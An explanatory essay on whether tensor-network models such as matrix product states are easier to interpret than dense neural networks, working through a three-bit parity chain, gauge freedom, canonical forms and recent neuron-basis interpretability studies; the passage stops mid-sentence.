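# Are Tensor-Network Models Easier to Inspect than Dense Neural Networks? Gauge Freedom, Canonical Forms and Quantum-Information Measures

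## Tensor-network models and the claim that they are transparent

A tensor network represents a very large array of numbers as a product of many small arrays. Physicists developed the method to describe quantum systems of many particles, for which a full description grows exponentially with the number of particles, and numerical analysts independently arrived at the same constructions. Since about 2016, researchers have also trained tensor networks directly on data to classify images, model probability distributions or detect anomalies. Some of them claim that these models are more transparent than dense neural networks, the ordinary kind built from full weight matrices with a nonlinear function at each neuron. The claim has a mathematical basis, but it combines several different things that a person might want from a transparent model, and a small worked example is enough to distinguish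 them.

### The matrix product state

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. A table giving the probability of every combination of answers to N yes-or-no questions has N indices. Contracting two tensors means multiplying them and summing over an index they share. Matrix multiplication, C(i,k) = Σⱼ A(i,j) B(j,k), is a familiar example. A tensor network is a large tensor written as smaller tensors joined by contracted indices.

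The simplest network is a chain. Physicists call it a matrix product state, or MPS, and numerical analysts call it a tensor train. Every entry of the large tensor T is a product of matrices, one per feature:

T(s₁, s₂, …, s_N) = A₁(s₁) A₂(s₂) ⋯ A_N(s_N)

The value s₁ of the first feature selects one matrix from the first small tensor, s₂ selects one from the second, and so on down the chain. The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so multiplying the matrices in order gives one number. A bond is the index that two neighbouring tensors share and that the multiplication sums over. The bond dimension, χ, is the number of values this index can take.

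If each of N features takes d values, the full table has d^N entries. The chain has only about N·d·χ² numbers, because each of its N tensors holds d matrices of size χ by χ. Images in MNIST, the standard test set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so with d = 2 the full table would have about 10^236 entries. Ran and Su (2023), in *Tensor network for interpretable and efficient quantum-inspired machine learning*, cite MPS models that generate such digits accurately with about 10^8 parameters, which corresponds to a bond dimension χ of roughly 250.

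One can put any tensor into chain form exactly by reshaping it into a matrix, splitting off one index with a singular value decomposition, and repeating. But the bond dimensions then grow exponentially towards the middle of the chain, and the saving appears only when one discards the small singular values. The bond dimension χ limits how strongly the features on one side of a bond can depend on those on the other. At χ = 1 every matrix is a single number and the table is a product of one factor per feature, so the features of a probability model in this form are independent. Strong correlations across a bond require a larger χ. In *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023) treat the saving as conditional on the ranks, the shape of the network and how one arranges the data in it.

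### The chain as a classifier and as a Born machine

Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*, used an MPS to store the weights of an image classifier and tested it on MNIST. The recipe begins by turning each feature x into a short vector φ(x). A common choice for a pixel brightness between 0 and 1 is (cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2)). Multiplying one component from each of these vectors, in every possible combination, gives a product feature map with d^N entries, and the classifier's score is a weighted sum of them:

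f(x) = Σ W(s₁, …, s_N) φ(x₁)ₛ₁ ⋯ φ(x_N)ₛ_N

The weight tensor W is the MPS. An extra index on one of its tensors gives one score per class. The contraction can proceed one tensor at a time, so there is no need to write out the d^N terms.

The map φ(x) = (1, x) makes the role of W easy to see. With two features, the score is W₀₀ + W₁₀x₁ + W₀₁x₂ + W₁₁x₁x₂, so each entry of the large tensor W is the coefficient of one interaction between features. The score is linear in W and depends nonlinearly on the input only through φ, which the designer fixed in advance. However, the trained parameters are the entries of the small tensors, and each entry of W is a sum of products of many of these parameters.

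A Born machine uses the same chain to model a probability distribution. The MPS stores an amplitude Ψ(x) for each input, and the probability is its squared absolute value, P(x) = |Ψ(x)|², scaled so that the probabilities add to one. The model is named after the Born rule of quantum mechanics. Squaring keeps the probabilities from going negative even though the amplitudes may be negative or complex. Because of the chain form, the computation needed to sum out features grows in proportion to N for a fixed bond dimension, whereas for a sum over the full table it would grow exponentially.

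### Three-bit parity, a chain with readable weights

Consider a model of three bits that gives equal probability to the four strings containing an even number of ones: 000, 011, 101 and 110. As a Born machine it has amplitude 1/2 on each of these, hence probability 1/4, and amplitude zero on the other four strings. Two values per bond suffice, with the following tensors and an overall factor of 1/2:

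- First tensor: the row (1, 0) for bit 0 and the row (0, 1) for bit 1.
- Middle tensor: the identity matrix I for bit 0, and for bit 1 the swap matrix X, which exchanges the two entries of a row.
- Last tensor: the column with entries 1, 0 for bit 0 and the column with entries 0, 1 for bit 1.

Take the string 011. The first bit gives (1, 0). The second bit is a one, so X turns this into (0, 1). The third bit is a one, and (0, 1) times the column with entries 0, 1 is 1. Multiplying by the factor of 1/2 gives the amplitude. Had the third bit been a zero, the row and the column would not have matched and the product would have been zero. The same steps cover every case:

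| First two bits | Row after bit 1 | Row after bit 2 | Third bit with a nonzero amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 10 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 11 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

On either bond, the row is (1, 0) when the number of ones so far is even and (0, 1) when it is odd, so the bond value is the running parity. The first tensor starts the parity count, the middle one keeps or flips the parity, and the last checks it against the final bit. Someone who understands this can extend the model to any length by repeating the middle tensor and adjusting the overall factor. For N bits, the chain holds 8(N − 1) numbers. For three bits that is 16, twice the size of the table it replaces, but for twenty bits it is 152, compared with 1,048,576 for the table.

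The example also works as a classifier. The cosine and sine map sends 0 to (1, 0) and 1 to (0, 1), so each bit string picks out one entry of the tensor, and the chain returns 1/2 for even strings and zero for odd ones.

This example partly supports the claim that tensor networks are transparent, but a person chose these tensors by hand to be legible. Infinitely many other sets of tensors give the same eight amplitudes, and a training objective that depends only on the amplitudes does not favor this one.

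### How advocates argue for transparency

Ran and Su call tensor networks a "white-box" tool. They take interpretability to be the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. They argue that deep networks do badly by this definition because strong nonlinearity mostly prevents a rigorous understanding of the mathematics, leaving after-the-fact explanations that may depend on the particular data or model. Probabilistic models such as Bayesian networks and Boltzmann machines, by contrast, are reputed to be intrinsically interpretable because people can follow statistical reasoning. An MPS under the Born rule is also a probabilistic model, so Ran and Su infer that its interpretability is "akin to or possibly beyond" that of classical models, with the concepts of quantum information as a further aid. For instance, entanglement entropy helps to explain which states a chain of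 limited bond dimension can represent, and researchers have also used it to rank features by importance.

In a more recent review, *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*, Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026) base the case for transparency on three structural properties. In their account, gauge freedom, the ability to change the small tensors without changing what the network computes, gives control over the internal representation. Canonical forms, rules for choosing among the equivalent sets of tensors, make information locally accessible. Quantum-information measures such as entropy and mutual information give precise metrics of what the model captures and how its features interact. Valverde and colleagues regard all three as consequences of the formalism itself, whereas explanation methods for neural networks are added afterwards.

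Some of these steps are mathematically proven and need no experiment. An MPS under the Born rule defines a probability distribution. Because its tensors form a chain, one can compute marginal and conditional probabilities exactly, and the computation stays manageable as features are added.

The step from "probabilistic" to "interpretable" is much weaker. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) rated common model families for intrinsic interpretability on a five-point scale. Linear regression got 5 and neural networks 1. Boltzmann machines, one of Ran and Su's two examples of a white box, got 2, on the grounds that the interactions among all the units make it hard to discern how particular inputs influence outputs. Generative models as a class also got 2. The scores are the reviewers' judgements, not measurements, and the scale has no entry for tensor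 networks. Still, they show that specialists do not treat a probabilistic output as sufficient for interpretability. A Bayesian network is readable largely because its designer has named the variables and drawn arrows for the dependencies between them, whereas the bonds of a trained MPS have no names. The MPS does improve on a Boltzmann machine in tractability, since exact marginals of a large Boltzmann machine are generally infeasible to compute.

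Valverde and colleagues weaken their own appeal to gauge freedom elsewhere in the same review, where they observe that it makes a model's internal structure harder to interpret or reverse-engineer and recommend it for that reason as a protection for private training data. It is hard to see how gauge freedom alone could make weights more readable. At most it lets a model's owner look for a readable set of tensors among the equivalent ones, which helps only if a canonical form yields one.

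Neither group of advocates presents the matter as settled. Ran and Su write that a systematic framework of interpretability based on quantum physics needs significantly more work. Valverde and colleagues note that the field has no standard metrics for the interpretability of these models and little validation on complex real-world models. They also warn that guarantees from gauge freedom do not necessarily carry over to neural networks converted into tensor form after training. In the latest version of their survey, from November 2026, Wang and colleagues still describe interpretability as largely underexplored, and they leave open which physical concepts, including gauge freedom, remain meaningful in neural systems.

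### Reading weights, querying the model, understanding it

Distinguishing weight inspection from model queries resolves much of the disagreement. Weight inspection means reading meaning from individual tensors or parameters, such as recognising "keep or flip" in the middle tensor of the parity chain. A model query means computing an exact quantity from the whole model, such as the probability that the first bit is a one. Wetzel and colleagues similarly distinguish mechanistic interpretation, which explains the operations inside a model, from functional interpretation, which concerns the map from input to output.

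The parity chain allows both. To find the probability of a given first bit, one sums the squared amplitudes over the other two bits, and the chain lets one do this from the right-hand end inwards:

- Summing the last tensor's columns, each times its own transpose, gives I.
- Passing this through the middle tensor gives I·I·I + X·I·X = 2I.
- Closing with the first tensor's row, which has length one, and the squared factor 1/4 gives 1/4 × 2 = 1/2.

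We could do this calculation without noticing that the bond holds the parity. It would also have returned 1/2 for an equivalent chain whose tensors looked like random decimals. A query depends only on the function the network computes, whereas inspecting the weights can succeed with one set of tensors and fail with an equivalent set.

Such queries have an advantage over the usual explanations of black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that an explanation, as most people now use the word, is a separate model meant to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. A marginal computed from an MPS is a fact about the model itself. However, an MPS with 10^8 parameters could fit Rudin's description of a black box quite well, as a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and exact queries do not make it smaller.

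Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses them to sort its candidate models. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. The parity chain is simulatable because a person need only keep a tally. An MPS for MNIST with a bond dimension of 250 requires about fifty million multiplications for a single black-and-white image, far too many to work through by hand. Lipton likewise argues that even models known for their clarity, such as linear models and decision trees, may be less transparent than a compact neural network if they are sufficiently high-dimensional or deep.

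Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This is the sense of transparency closest to weight inspection, and the parity chain meets it completely. Whether a trained MPS meets it is an open question in each case, because someone has to discover what the bond values stand for. Lipton cautions that even the weights of a linear model are fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age or infancy. Tensor-network parameters are fragile in the same way, and they also depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent tensors.

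Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but tensor networks have no such guarantee in general. Wang and colleagues describe tensor-network optimisation as nonconvex and sensitive to the starting point, the choice of ranks and the order of the indices. Discarding the small singular values at one bond gives the best approximation of the matrix at that bond, but doing this at several bonds in turn need not give the best chain.

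A clinical study shows how different reading a model's weights can be from querying it. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) worked with logistic regression models that predict whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. They converted each model into a tensor train of 22 small tensors with bond dimension 2, then scrambled the tensors with a random gauge change. To test how well this protected privacy, they trained a classifier to identify, from a model's parameters, which of six patient cohorts had been in its training data. The classifier was right 93% of the time with the parameters of ordinary logistic regressions, but only 51% of the time with the scrambled tensors, where guessing gives 50%. The test looked for traces of training data rather than clinical meaning, but parameters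 that depend on a random scrambling are no better a starting point for a doctor looking for clinical meaning.

Yet the study calls the scrambled models interpretable, and they are in the sense that they can be queried. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues averaged out all features but one and measured how the predicted score changed when that feature rose by one unit. After rescaling, these sensitivities matched the coefficients of the original logistic regression almost perfectly. Because scrambling left the function unchanged, it preserved the sensitivities but did not stop attacks that used only the continuous outputs of these tensor trains, which still identified cohorts with 82% to 87% accuracy.

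They also fixed the cancer type and repeated the sensitivity calculation within each group, which a plain logistic regression cannot usefully do because its coefficients are the same for everyone. For pancreatic cancer, every sensitivity was close to zero. None of the pancreatic patients in the training cohort had responded to treatment, so the model could be right every time by predicting failure, whatever the other features were. The calculation was exact, but without knowledge of the cohort, its result might suggest that albumin, age and tumour mutations are irrelevant to how these patients respond.

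## Gauge freedom, and how dense networks compare

Gauge freedom arises at the bonds. Pick the bond between the first two tensors of an MPS, take any invertible χ by χ matrix G, and insert G times its inverse:

A₁(s₁) A₂(s₂) = [A₁(s₁) G] [G⁻¹ A₂(s₂)]

G G⁻¹ is the identity, so the product stays the same. But one can now store A₁(s₁)G as the first tensor and G⁻¹A₂(s₂) as the second, and these hold different numbers. The same freedom exists at every bond separately, so with a different matrix on each bond a tensor in the interior of the chain becomes

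A_k(s) → G_{k−1}⁻¹ A_k(s) G_k

The matrices G must not depend on the feature value s. They mix the values of the bond indices and leave the feature indices unchanged.

### Two more versions of the parity chain

The parity chain from the previous section has two bonds of dimension 2. We scramble it by putting a matrix with no special pattern on each bond. G₁, on the first bond, has rows (0.8, 0.3) and (−0.4, 1.1), and G₂, on the second, has rows (0.9, −0.7) and (0.4, 0.8). For comparison, we put the Hadamard matrix H on both bonds instead. H has rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 and is its own inverse. All three columns of the table below describe the same model, with the same overall factor of 1/2.

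| Tensor | Original | Scrambled by G₁ and G₂ | Changed by H |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, bit 0 (row) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.3) | (1, 1)/√2 |
| First, bit 1 (row) | (0, 1) | (−0.4, 1.1) | (1, −1)/√2 |
| Middle, bit 0 (two rows) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.87, −1.01), (0.68, 0.36) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Middle, bit 1 (two rows) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0.17, 1.09), (0.88, −0.24) | (1, 0), (0, −1) |
| Last, bit 0 (column) | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) | (1, 1)/√2 |
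| Last, bit 1 (column) | (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.9) | (1, −1)/√2 |

The scrambled chain still gives the correct outputs. For the string 011, the row (0.8, 0.3) times the middle matrix for a one gives (0.4, 0.8), and multiplying this by the column (0.7, 0.9) gives 0.28 + 0.72 = 1. For 010, the last step gives 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. But a reader can no longer see "keep or flip" in the middle tensor. The matrix for a zero is no longer even the identity, because the two bonds received different matrices. It would have remained the identity if both bonds had received G₁.

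The chain changed by H is perfectly readable, but its meaning is different. Both middle matrices are now diagonal, so the two bond values never mix, and each runs along the chain as a channel of its own. The first channel carries a constant. The second changes sign whenever a bit is one. At the far end the chain adds them together, and for a string with n ones the amplitude is

Ψ = ¼ [1 + (−1)ⁿ]

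The two channels add up to 1/2 when n is even and cancel when n is odd. Both are active on every string, and parity appears only when they interfere at the end, so no part of this version tracks parity by being in one of two states.

Someone who saw only the original chain would report that the model keeps a running count, while someone who saw only the Hadamard version would report that it superimposes a flat pattern and an alternating one. Both would be right about the function. Switching off a component and watching the effect is a standard test in interpretability research, but on a bond its result also depends on the gauge. If we set the first value of the second bond to zero in the original chain and rescale the probabilities, we delete the state "even so far", leaving only 011 and 101, with probability 1/2 each. The same change in the Hadamard version deletes the flat pattern, leaving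 amplitudes of equal size on all eight strings, each with probability 1/8.

### Which quantities can carry meaning

If two sets of tensors compute the same function, a property that differs between them cannot be a property of the function. When χ is at least 2, a suitable gauge can give any chosen entry of a nonzero interior matrix any value, including zero, so a large weight at position (1, 2) reflects the choice of gauge rather than the function.

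A gauge change preserves amplitudes, probabilities and everything computed from them. It also preserves the smallest bond dimension that a given cut requires, which is the rank of the large tensor reshaped into a matrix with the features on one side of the cut as rows and the rest as columns. Some relations among the weights are preserved too. In the parity chain, let B be the inverse of the middle matrix for a zero, multiplied by the middle matrix for a one. B describes what happens on the second bond when the middle bit changes from zero to one. A gauge change turns it into G₂⁻¹BG₂, which has the same eigenvalues. For the scrambled tensors, B has rows (0.95, 0.15) and (0.65, −0.95), which look as arbitrary as the rest, but its square is exactly the identity. From this, an analyst with only the scrambled chain could discover that the effect of changing the bit undoes itself when repeated.

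So weight inspection is still possible in principle if we look for combinations of this kind, but it is hard to know which combination to compute. B was an obvious candidate here only because we already knew the answer.

### Counting the redundancy

With d values per feature, an interior tensor holds d·χ² weights. The gauge freedom at each bond is an invertible χ by χ matrix, which has χ² free entries, and a long chain has about as many bonds as tensors. About 1/d of the weights are therefore redundant, or half when d = 2. *High-dimensional extreme eigenvalue problems* (2026) gives the exact number of independent directions for a tensor train as the total number of weights minus the sum of the squared bond dimensions.

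The weights of the three-bit parity chain can be changed in 16 independent directions. Each of its two bonds has four gauge directions, which leave the output unchanged, so only eight directions matter, as many as the table has entries. For twenty bits, 76 of the 152 directions are redundant. In a digit model with 784 black-and-white pixels and a bond dimension of 250, about 49 million of the 98 million are. At χ = 1, the only freedom left at a bond is to multiply one factor by a number and divide its neighbour by the same number. The factors of such a chain can be read directly, apart from their scale, but as a probability model the chain treats all features as independent.

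An open chain has no further hidden symmetries, provided that no bond is larger than its cut requires. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) states that two such tensor trains represent the same tensor if and only if invertible matrices on the bonds turn one into the other. *Matrix Product State Representations*, from the physics literature, likewise traces all the freedom in an open chain to matrix multiplications at the bonds. Larger bonds add freedom. For example, if the second bond of the parity chain has a third value and the corresponding row of the last tensor is filled with zeros, the middle tensor's entries for that value can be anything, since the last tensor multiplies them by zero. In general, no G relates one choice of entries to another. A trained chain can come close to this when a bond carries a value that barely affects the output. Large changes in some weights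 then make almost no difference to the output, even though the theorem formally applies.

Gauge freedom is harder to characterize in networks of other shapes. If the chain closes into a ring, the same conclusion needs a stronger full-rank condition called injectivity. Under this condition, the matrices on the bonds are unique up to a constant, according to *Quotient geometry of tensor ring decomposition* (2026). On two-dimensional grids, deciding whether different tensors represent the same thing can be impossible. In *The minimal canonical form of a tensor network*, Acuaviva, Makam and colleagues (2022) cite a proof that no algorithm can always determine whether a tensor, repeated across periodic grids, gives zero at every grid size. They prove instead that two tensors are gauge equivalent, up to taking limits, exactly when they give the same result for every permitted way of wiring copies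 together, not only on grids.

### The symmetries of a dense network

Now try the same manoeuvre on an ordinary hidden layer. It computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes Vh onward. Replacing W and b with GW and Gb, and V with VG⁻¹, preserves the output for every input to the activation function only if

ReLU(Gz) = G ReLU(z) for every vector z

This requirement allows G only to reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive factor. If z is minus a standard basis vector, the right-hand side is zero, so G cannot have negative entries. Suppose some row of G had two positive entries, and let z have 1 in one of those positions, a large negative number in the other and zeros elsewhere. That row would give zero on the left and a positive number on the right. Each row of an invertible G must therefore have exactly one positive entry. The Hadamard matrix,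 harmless in the parity chain, already fails for z = (1, −1). Applying ReLU and then H gives (0.71, 0.71), while applying H and then ReLU gives (0, 1.41).

Particular networks can also have accidental equivalences, for instance if a neuron never fires. But a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons has only 1,000 continuous directions of rescaling, while a bond of dimension 1,000 has a million gauge directions. The nonlinearity acts on one neuron at a time, which gives the layer what much of the interpretability literature calls a privileged basis. A bilinear layer also has one, because it multiplies its two linear functions elementwise.

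Many recent language models use gated neurons, whose activation is a smooth function of one linear function of the input, multiplied by a second linear function. Multiplying the second function by any nonzero number and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. If that number is negative, the neuron's positive and negative activations swap signs, but the same activations stay grouped together, so only the choice of which group is positive is a convention.

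Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, also contain parts that behave exactly like bonds. An attention head moves information between positions in a text. It scores how relevant position j is to position i by computing xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ, where the row vectors x describe the two positions. Only the product of the query matrix W_Q and the transposed key matrix W_Kᵀ matters, so replacing W_Q with W_Q G and W_Kᵀ with G⁻¹W_Kᵀ, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the score unchanged. The value and output matrices W_V and W_O have the same freedom, because they affect what the head copies only through their product W_V W_O. Every standard attention head therefore has gauge freedom, although Valverde and colleagues present it as a defining feature that distinguishes tensor networks from other architectures.

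The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, also has a gauge freedom. With the commonly used RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, one can absorb the normalisation's scale factors into the neighbouring weights, then rotate the whole stream and adjust those weights so that the network's output stays the same.

| Internal index | Changes that preserve the function | Continuous directions |
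|---|---|---|
| MPS bond of dimension χ | Any invertible matrix | χ² |
| Layer of n ReLU neurons | Reordering and positive rescaling | n |
| Value-output product, head size h | Any invertible matrix | h² |
| Query-key product, head size h | Any invertible matrix | h² |
| Query-key product with rotary position encoding | Rotation and rescaling within each pair of coordinates | h |
| Residual stream of width m | Rotation or reflection | m(m − 1)/2 |

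Many language models use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the position in the text. A matrix G must commute with those rotations, which removes most of its freedom.

Dense networks therefore largely avoid gauge freedom in their neurons but retain it elsewhere. This redundancy is a small share of the parameters. For an attention head of size 128 in a model of width 4,096, the value-output freedom is 16,384 directions out of about a million weights, or 1.6%, whereas half the parameters of an MPS with d = 2 are redundant.

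### Whether the neurons are readable

Training can align concepts with a preferred basis, but it does not have to, and for several years most researchers thought it did not. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a pattern across many neurons. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) still holds that one can very rarely interpret an individual neuron in a straightforward way.

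On that view, one must look for a better basis, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet and found the features more interpretable than neurons. For 82% of the features, even the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. This is good evidence that the features don't correspond to single neurons, but weaker evidence that the neurons are meaningless, since a feature of the residual stream can combine the outputs of many neurons that are each interpretable.

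*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of how much a preferred basis helps. The team looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents … are" and "The parent … is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the internal units by influence. On 40 further pairs, they then replaced all but the top-ranked units with their average values. A set of units is faithful if the model keeps its preference for the right verb. Faithful sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were individual neurons, measured directly after the nonlinearity, than when they were coordinates of the same block's output, one matrix multiplication later. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the elementwise nonlinearity, which gives the neurons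 a privileged basis that the outputs lack. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, on a par with the features of sparse autoencoders. However, agreement is a simple grammatical task, and people may not be able to explain what a small set of influential neurons does.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much bolder case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He retrained Inception v1 on the same data and at the same size, but with later architectural improvements, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He and his colleagues had found almost none in the original. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and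 negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Three years earlier, an automated project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

Much of this difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes neurons that begin responding to related things during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain the string "iy". To someone who didn't know this history, the neuron might seem to detect a mixture of unrelated things. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on the definition of "one thing", and he asks readers to treat them as a rough indication.

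Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides stronger tests. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, a separate model distinguished random text from passages that make a neuron fire with 95% accuracy, although this is an easy test. More impressively, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, within the range where it fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

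*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, reached a conclusion partly similar to Goodfire's with a different method. Shone and Dunlap examined the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as the inputs that make it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John", which explains a seemingly arbitrary mixture of inputs. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally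 represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A neuron that adds one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes would pass Shone and Dunlap's test every time, but an audit of its activations would class it as having two functions. Their result shows that such a neuron is usually unambiguous in context, which is enough to trace a single prediction but not to assign each neuron a single meaning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers selected neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

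*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, relays three objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but it did not change his overall picture of the field.

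*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues had reported. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study did not examine what the neurons mean, so its result does not contradict the audits. But even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could follow 286,000 of them by hand for one token, so the largest model would fail Lipton's test of simulatability, as a large MPS does.

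Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers are looking at different parts of the model. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Part of the reasoning is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This division happens to match the symmetries in the table above, where the residual stream, unlike the neurons, has a continuous rotational freedom.

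### Is gauge freedom a help or an obstacle?

Valverde and colleagues call the redundancy "a powerful mathematical tool", and for computation it is. A suitable choice of gauge can reduce the contraction of an entire chain with itself to a contraction of one tensor. *Tutorial 3*, an online lesson on gauge freedom, calls the freedom a nuisance in some respects but shows how to use it to make the error from compressing one tensor equal the error in the whole network. *Les Houches Lecture Notes on Tensor Networks* (2025) adds that gauge freedom can make algorithms more numerically stable. These benefits help someone run the model, whether or not anyone understands what a bond value stands for.

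A better reason to think gauge freedom could help a reader is that one can choose new coordinates on an MPS bond after training without changing what the model computes. If training had produced the scrambled parity chain, a change of gauge could have recovered the running count with no loss of accuracy. Unreadable neurons in a ReLU layer can't be repaired exactly in this way. When a concept in a dense network is spread across many neurons, the usual remedy is to train a sparse autoencoder, whose features only approximate the original activations.

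However, an exact change of coordinates is useful only to someone who knows which coordinates to look for. Training gives little guidance, because a loss that depends only on the outputs does not change along any gauge direction. The usual penalty on the sum of squared weights narrows the choice, but rotating a bond leaves that sum the same. A penalty on absolute values would favour tensors with many zeros. For the parity chain, the absolute values sum to 8 in the original version and about 9.7 in the Hadamard version, so this penalty would select the running count. But the whole difference comes from the two end tensors. The versions tie in the middle tensor, where the computation happens, so it would be odd to decide what the model is doing from the penalty on its end tensors.

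Dense networks have this problem to a lesser degree. Their nonlinearity singles out the neurons as coordinates, and the 2026 evidence suggests that in large language models those neurons are often meaningful, though how often remains in dispute. Arora and colleagues' hundredfold difference suggests how much a reader may lose by working in coordinates that the architecture does not single out, which is the case at every bond of an MPS. The comparison is indirect, since they studied a transformer on one grammatical task, but it counts against treating gauge freedom as an aid to weight inspection. Very few choices of G will make a chain readable, and a random one will almost always scramble it.

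## Canonical forms and what they leave undecided

A canonical form narrows the equivalent sets of tensors to one or a small family, usually for a computational purpose. *A Practical Guide to the Numerical Implementation of Tensor Networks I* (2022) explains that most tensor-network algorithms work correctly only after one fixes the gauge in a prescribed way. However, the tensors that suit an algorithm can be very different from those that suit a reader, as the parity chain shows.

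### A sweep along the chain

The standard construction relies on the QR decomposition. It factors a matrix into Q, whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other (orthonormal), and R, which has zeros below its diagonal. Take the scrambled parity chain from the previous section:

1. Write the first tensor as a matrix with one row for each value of the first bit. The rows are (0.8, 0.3) and (−0.4, 1.1).
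2. Factor this matrix. Q has rows (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89), and R has rows (0.89, −0.22) and (0, 1.12).
3. Keep Q as the new first tensor and multiply R into the middle tensor, so that the product stays the same.
4. Stack the middle tensor's two matrices into one matrix with four rows, factor that, and multiply its R into the last tensor.

Every tensor except the last now satisfies Σₛ A(s)ᵀA(s) = I, so the chain is in left-canonical form. A sweep from the other end gives the right-canonical form, with Σₛ A(s)A(s)ᵀ = I. Sweeping from both ends towards a chosen tensor gives a mixed canonical form, with that tensor as the orthogonality centre. A singular value decomposition can replace QR at each step. It takes longer but also shows how strongly the two sides of a bond depend on each other.

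The sweep has removed the stretching and skewing that G₁ introduced, but the first tensor still doesn't match the original. Its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1) turned by about 27 degrees. The same sweep leaves the original and Hadamard versions unchanged apart from overall factors, so the model has at least three left-canonical forms. *A quantum inspired approach to learning dynamical laws from data* (2022) notes that the left-canonical condition removes only part of the gauge freedom. Each bond can still be rotated or reflected. For a bond of dimension 250, this leaves 31,125 of the original 62,500 gauge directions.

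### What becomes local at the centre

We now put the orthogonality centre, C, on the middle tensor. In the original version, the end tensors already satisfy their conditions, so we only need to move the factor of 1/2 into the middle. This gives C(0) = I/2 and C(1) = X/2. When we contract the chain with itself, the parts to the left and right of C each reduce to an identity matrix. Three quantities then depend only on C.

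The first is the norm, the sum of all the squared amplitudes, which equals the sum of the squared entries of C. The squares of four entries of 1/2 add up to 1, as they should for a probability model.

The second is the reduced density matrix of the feature at the centre, which describes that feature after one has summed out all the others. For real tensors it is

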